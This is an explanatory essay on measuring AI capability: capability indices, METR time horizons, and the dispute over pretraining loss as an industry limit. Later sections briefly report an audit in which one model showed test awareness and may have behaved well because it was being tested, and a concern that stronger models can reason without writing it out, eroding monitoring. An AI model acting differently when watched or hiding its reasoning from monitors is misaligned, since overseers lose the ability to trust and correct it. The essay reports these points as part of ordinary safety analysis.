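Measuring how fast AI is improving requires a way to tell which of two systems is more capable. This is easy if one system is better at every task, because nobody has to decide which tasks matter most.

Suppose three AI systems take three tests and get these scores out of 100:

| System | Translation | Programming | Forecasting |
|---|---|---|---|
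| A | 80 | 70 | 60 |
| B | 70 | 60 | 55 |
| C | 50 | 90 | 65 |

A dominates B because it does better on every test, so A has the higher average whatever weight we give each test. A and C are harder to compare because each does better on at least one test. If the three tests count equally, A leads by 70 to 68.3. If the tester adds a second programming test, in another language, and each system scores the same on it as on the first, A still averages 70, but C rises to 73.8 and takes the lead. The systems are the same, but the new test has unintentionally raised programming's share of the average from a third to half.

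The longer the list of tests, the less often one system wins them all. If two systems had an even, independent chance of winning each test, one of them would win all three tests in a quarter of comparisons, but all ten tests in only one comparison in 512. Real abilities tend to rise together, so one real model beats another on every test more often than this, especially when it is a larger version of the other. But the result always depends on which tests are included, and Leike and Hutter proved that no system dominates another when the list includes every computable environment.

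### Fitting a capability index

Comparisons between AI models rarely start from a complete table of scores. Old models never took the newest tests, and new models would get almost everything right on the old ones. Epoch AI's capability index deals with this by working out the models' abilities and the tests' difficulties together, much as chess organisations work out ratings from the results of games. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, describe the method. Each model has a single ability, and each test has a difficulty and a slope. The expected score follows an S-shaped curve, which we can write as

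score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty))).

A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. A much weaker model scores close to zero, or whatever it would get by guessing, and a much stronger one scores close to 100%. The test can therefore separate models only if their abilities are near its difficulty, and a steeper slope makes that range narrower. With a slope of 1, raising a model's ability from two units below the difficulty to two units above raises its expected score from 12% to 88%. With a slope of 3, the same change raises it from almost 0% to almost 100%.

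For example, suppose two tests both have a slope of 1, and we set the difficulty of the easier one at 0:

| Model | Easy test | Hard test | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 73% | Not taken | 1 |
| Q | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| R | Not taken | 73% | 4 |

P scored 73% on the easy test, which puts its ability one unit above that test's difficulty of 0. Q scored 88%, which puts it two units above. Q scored only 27% on the hard test, so that test is one unit above Q, at a difficulty of 3. R is one unit above the hard test, so its ability is 4. R is therefore three units more capable than P, although they never took the same test. The fit also predicts that R would score 98% on the easy test and P would score 12% on the hard one.

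Real scores never fit this neatly, so a computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that come closest to matching all the scores. Ho and colleagues used about 40 benchmarks and 200 models. As with utilities, the zero point and the unit of the scale are arbitrary, so a model with an index of 150 isn't one and a half times as capable as one with an index of 100.

The choice of measure affects other estimates too. Ho and colleagues used the index to estimate how fast algorithms improve and found that, each year, developers need about a sixth as much training computation as the year before to reach the same score. John Crox's comparison with Cotra's forecast used a threefold yearly gain.

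### What a single number hides

A model that is excellent at mathematics but poor at writing may have the same index as a model with the opposite strengths. Ho and colleagues admit that describing a model by one number is an oversimplification. A single number works to the extent that models which do well on one test do well on the others, much like *g* in people. They add that developers can optimise a model for particular benchmarks without making it better in general, and that benchmarks rarely capture the complexity of real work.

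The score is also uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4, so a model that scores 156 may not be better.

The way people run the tests can matter as much. On Anthropic's own version of the index, its Claude Fable 5.2 scores 179.4 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scores 176.4. But according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in the publicly available one. That difference alone could account for the three-point lead.

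### Measuring ability in hours

METR's time horizon measures a model's capability in a unit everyone understands, the time a task takes skilled people. To estimate it, METR fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and finds the task length at which it reaches 50%.

Suppose a model has a time horizon of four hours, meaning that it succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person four hours, and its odds of success halve each time the task length doubles. On one-hour tasks its odds are four to one, so it succeeds 80% of the time, while on sixteen-hour tasks it succeeds 20% of the time. Someone who needs it to succeed 99% of the time can trust it only with tasks that take a person less than two and a half minutes. Whether the model looks close to replacing a programmer can therefore depend on how much reliability the job requires.

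A four-hour time horizon in METR's tests refers to tasks that take a person four hours, though the model may finish them in ten minutes. The figure also depends on whom METR timed. Someone who wrote a program may need ten minutes to fix a fault that would take a newcomer two hours, so a model that can fix it will appear to have a longer horizon if METR timed the newcomer. The tasks are mostly in software, so the figure doesn't show how well a model would negotiate a contract or run a clinic.

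This method has a ceiling. Once a model succeeds at more than half of even the longest tasks, the curve doesn't fall to 50% within the range of the test. Researchers can say only that the horizon is longer than their longest tasks, or extend the curve and hope it keeps its shape. Raising the ceiling takes a lot of human work. If three people each did 100 tasks of 40 hours, the timing alone would take 12,000 hours, or about six years of full-time work for one person. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

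The index and the time horizon give different estimates of how much progress accelerated in 2024. Epoch AI found that the best index score began to rise 90% faster in April, while the time horizon began to grow 40% faster in October.

### Prediction as a yardstick

Pretraining loss doesn't have this kind of ceiling, and measuring it requires only text that the model hasn't seen. On 22 November 2026, Pachocki proposed it as a common measure for all developers and published the figures for OpenAI's own models, even though they would show competitors where the company stood. Cotra and Denain (2026) explain in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the figures cover 13 models and were measured on text from OpenAI's own code.

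The loss uses natural logarithms, as Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains. A loss of L therefore means that the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of e^(−L), where "typically" refers to the geometric mean. These are some of the figures, as overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and 机器之心 report them:

| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
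|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 42% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 47% |
| OpenAI's unreleased model of November 2026 | 0.732 | 48% |
| Where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | About 50% |

The gain from 37% to 47% compounds with each token, so over 1,000 tokens of code, GPT-6.2 Astra would give the whole text a probability roughly 10¹⁰⁰ times as high as GPT-3.5 would.

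Pachocki connected the falls in loss with new abilities. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists fluent conversation first, then expert-level cybersecurity, and most recently results on open mathematical problems, which came at a loss of about 0.76. Pachocki also argued that loss summarises a broad range of abilities in one number, may signal abilities that nobody has tested for yet, and can be measured before a model goes through reinforcement learning. He proposed that developers agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross them until they understand their models' behaviour and have better tools for monitoring it.

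This assumes that people can tell in advance roughly what a model with a given loss will be able to do. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the scale. Developers can forecast a model's loss quite well, but so far they have learned which abilities come with that loss only after building the model. A limit would have to be cautious enough to allow for this uncertainty.

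On 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed people. Constantin reports that these limits could loosen as safety methods and people's own abilities improve, and that developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman called perplexity OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ".

The comparison with IQ doesn't quite fit, because an IQ score shows where someone stands among other people, while a loss of 0.76 doesn't show how a model compares with anybody. People rarely need to give a probability for every possible next word, and a machine could do this better than any person without being able to run a business. Before the proposal could set a limit relative to people, somebody would have to compare models with people on other tasks. Altman and Brockman suggested that the first limit depend on whether people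 can still monitor what models do, but they didn't say where to set it or who would check that developers respected it.

### Whether the losses are comparable

Even losses for models from the same company can be hard to compare when the models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models give a line of code the same probability, with a total loss of 12. If one splits the line into 12 tokens and the other into 10, their average losses per token are 1 and 1.2, although they predict the line equally well. GPT-4o divides text differently from GPT-4, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that OpenAI's published figures may not correct for this.

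The fall in loss in OpenAI's figures also shows an odd acceleration. Cotra and Denain found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the acceleration might come from how OpenAI measured the loss, because OpenAI tests on code and newer models train on more of it. Mowshowitz doubted this but pointed out that OpenAI admits it had only a small amount of text to test on.

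The capability index began to rise faster about two years before loss began to fall faster, so the two can't measure the same quantity. If the figures are right, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Judging by loss alone, one would conclude that OpenAI's models had hardly become more intelligent in that time.

### Kaplan's comparisons

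Kaplan, who is Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December. He thought loss an excellent research tool but gave three reasons not to base a limit on it. The first was that it misses everything a model learns after pretraining. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, and 机器之心 both report the comparisons that Kaplan used, with scores from Anthropic's version of the index:

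| Model | Loss | Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

Losses from different companies aren't comparable, but losses within each company are useful for testing whether better prediction implies greater intelligence.

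GPT-4o and o1 predict text equally well, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher, so a model can become far more successful without becoming a better predictor. Computing power still matters, because reasoning models such as o1 use extra computation in later training and when answering, which makes them more successful without changing their pretraining loss.

GPT-4.5 challenges the inference more directly because it has a lower loss than o3 but a lower index score. A limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3. If we judge models by both measures, o3 dominates GPT-4o and o1, but neither o3 nor GPT-4.5 dominates the other.

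Still, GPT-4.5 scores ten points more than GPT-4o, and neither of them is a reasoning model. This suggests that better prediction does help when two models have had similar later training. Anthropic's recent models, for which 机器之心 also gives the figures, fit that pattern:

| Anthropic model | Loss | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
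| Unreleased, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased, September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Unreleased, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

These seven models form 21 pairs, and in 20 of them the model with the lower loss has the higher index. The exception is the pair of Opus 5.5 and the unreleased model from August. But Anthropic was also improving its later training during the same months, so this agreement doesn't show how much of the gain in the index came from better prediction.

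Kaplan concluded that a model's loss gives a rough minimum for its abilities but no maximum. Raschka's explanation is that pretraining gives a model knowledge, later training lets it access that knowledge, and the surrounding software lets it apply the knowledge to a task. A model with little knowledge can't do much, but one with a lot may not be able to use it.

### Gaming a limit, and what developers would do instead

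Kaplan's second objection was that developers could easily make their models' loss look worse than it is. They could change how training ends, or train on a somewhat different objective, without weakening the finished product. Customers don't pay for low loss, so this would cost a company almost nothing. To get a worse score on a capability index, the company would have to sell a worse model or lie about the results.

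Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It gives zero probability to every text containing a Z, so its loss on those texts is infinite, but it could be arbitrarily capable in every other way. Flawed measures usually make a system look better than it is, as the reward did for the traffic controllers in section four. Here the loss makes the model look worse than it is, which is what a developer facing a limit on loss would want.

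The third objection was that limiting only pretraining would push companies to train smaller models with more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier. Anthropic uses thousands of tasks for reinforcement learning, and 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) says the company has evidence that flawed tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

Kaplan also compared four models that had received the same later training. An automated audit gave each a score for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better. The smallest model, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19, followed by Sonnet 5.5 with 3.10, Opus 5.5 with 2.79 and Fable 5.2 with 2.67. The models with stronger pretraining behaved better. Kaplan called this preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 showed the most awareness that it was being tested and may have behaved well for that reason. The sample is also small, with only four models from one company.

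A serious counterargument is that reasoning models with stronger pretraining can do more without writing out their reasoning, which developers read to monitor them. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) gave this as one reason OpenAI can rely less and less on such monitoring. Kaplan accepts that the problem exists but argues that the monitoring models will improve too. Neither company has published evidence that settles which danger is greater.

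Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add three measurements: a capability index taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI is speeding up AI research. These cover more of what people worry about. But using several measurements brings back the problem of systems A and C, because a model may be below the limit on one and above the limit on another. The developers would have to agree on whether crossing any single limit is enough to stop.

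### Computing power makes a poorer yardstick

Both sides of this dispute think loss is a better guide to a model's abilities than the amount of computation used to train it. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, disclosed on the same day that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that were the most capable available, and that many took far less. Outsiders had generally assumed that the models took more. Kaplan thought a company might be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding that figure in a single training run, because algorithms are improving so quickly.

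机器之心 notes that laws in California and New York use 10²⁶ operations to define the frontier models that must meet extra safety requirements. A highly capable model could fall below that threshold. Anthropic has been asking for a threshold of 10²⁵ since June 2026.

But Kaplan also said that computing power may still be the most important resource for AI research, since companies need it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning. Pachocki goes further in *An Alien Mind*, arguing that over several years, AI becomes more intelligent as developers move to larger computers. He sees new algorithms largely as discoveries made along the way, because researchers with more computing power tend to find more of them. These positions are compatible because a company's total computing power can be a good guide to how capable its models will become, even though the computation used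 in one training run doesn't reliably indicate how capable that model is.

### How much models improve at a fixed loss

Ivanov estimated how much of recent progress would survive a limit on loss. He took 19 reasoning models that anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026, with between eight billion and a trillion parameters. He measured the loss of the pretrained model behind each one, adjusted it for the different ways of dividing text into tokens, and fitted a formula of this form:

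index = constant − a × loss + 6.9 × years since the first release.

If two models have equally good pretraining but one comes out a year later, the later one should score 6.9 points higher on Epoch AI's index, with an uncertainty range of 4.8 to 9.0 points. The best downloadable models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so about half of their yearly progress (6.9/13.3, or 52%) came without any improvement in loss. The formula fits well, with an R² of 0.90.

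The result hardly changed when Ivanov measured loss on web pages or other text instead of code. This weakens Ord's worry about code, at least for these models.

If the estimate also held for the leading companies, a limit on loss would at most halve the speed of progress, though the remaining speed could be anywhere from 35% to 75% of the present one. Ivanov is unsure whether it does hold for them. There is also reason to expect a smaller slowdown, because developers were free to improve pretraining as well during these 18 months. Under a limit, they would move researchers and computers to other kinds of training, so models at a fixed loss would probably improve faster than before.

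Ivanov's estimate supports the inference from prediction to intelligence more than Kaplan's comparisons do, because it attributes about half of the improvement to better prediction. Kaplan chose pairs of models that show how far loss and success can diverge, while Ivanov's formula describes how the two usually change together across 19 models from several developers.

### What "superhuman" has to specify

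None of these yardsticks shows by itself whether a system is superhuman. Suppose a company announces that its AI system translates contracts at a superhuman level, and an independent test gives these results:

| Translator | Time taken | Errors per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | One minute | 4 |
| AI system, checking its own work | One hour | 3 |
| Average professional | One day | 6 |
| Best specialist | One day | 2 |
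| Average professional using the AI system | One day | 1 |

The AI system makes fewer errors than the average professional but more than the best specialist, so whether the announcement is true depends on which humans it refers to. It also depends on the time available. If the client needs the contract within an hour, the system easily outperforms both people because neither can finish in time.

The result also depends on which tools are allowed. The professional who uses the AI system does better than the system or the specialist, so the system surpasses people only if they aren't allowed to use it. A test that gave the system a legal database while the people worked from memory would be unfair to the people. Cost can also change the result. If an hour of the system's work costs $5 and the specialist charges $800, the client could buy 160 translations from the system for the specialist's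 fee, but this would help only if somebody could tell which one was best.

The comparison also depends on how the goal is defined. Counting errors gives a misplaced comma the same weight as a clause that says the opposite of what it should. Suppose one in eight of the AI system's errors is serious, compared with one in sixty of the average professional's, and a serious error does twenty times as much harm as a minor one. When the system works for one minute, its errors, weighted by harm, add up to 3.5 + 0.5 × 20 = 13.5 per 1,000 words, compared with 5.9 + 0.1 × 20 = 7.9 for the professional. By this measure, the average professional does better than the system, despite making more errors.

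A claim of superhuman ability has to specify the tasks, the goal, the tools, the time, the cost and the people the system is compared with. This is fairly easy for a narrow claim. For example, chess programs beat the best human players under ordinary tournament rules, and hardly anyone disputes what that means.

The hardest part of defining superhuman intelligence is settling the range of tasks at which a machine must outperform people. Requiring it to outperform them at every task would be too strict, since a machine could transform the world and still be bad at plumbing. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki argued that machine intelligence isn't directly comparable to human intelligence, and that an AI system can become very useful or very dangerous once it surpasses enough human abilities, even if it doesn't surpass all of them. How many it must surpass depends on which abilities they are. A system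 that was superhuman only at breaking into computers could do more harm than one that was superhuman at fifty board games.

Averaging over many tests is less strict than requiring dominance, but it can easily mislead. Pachocki notes that current training methods improve easily measured abilities faster than hard-to-measure ones. A model that scores 95% on ninety easily marked tests and 20% on ten messy ones averages 87.5%, but it may fail at every job that depends on the ten.

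Systems also become harder to judge as they surpass people in more ways. In chess, two programs can play each other, and in mathematics a computer can check a proof, so comparisons still work far above the human level. With legal advice or political judgement, the people marking the answers may be worse at the task than the system.
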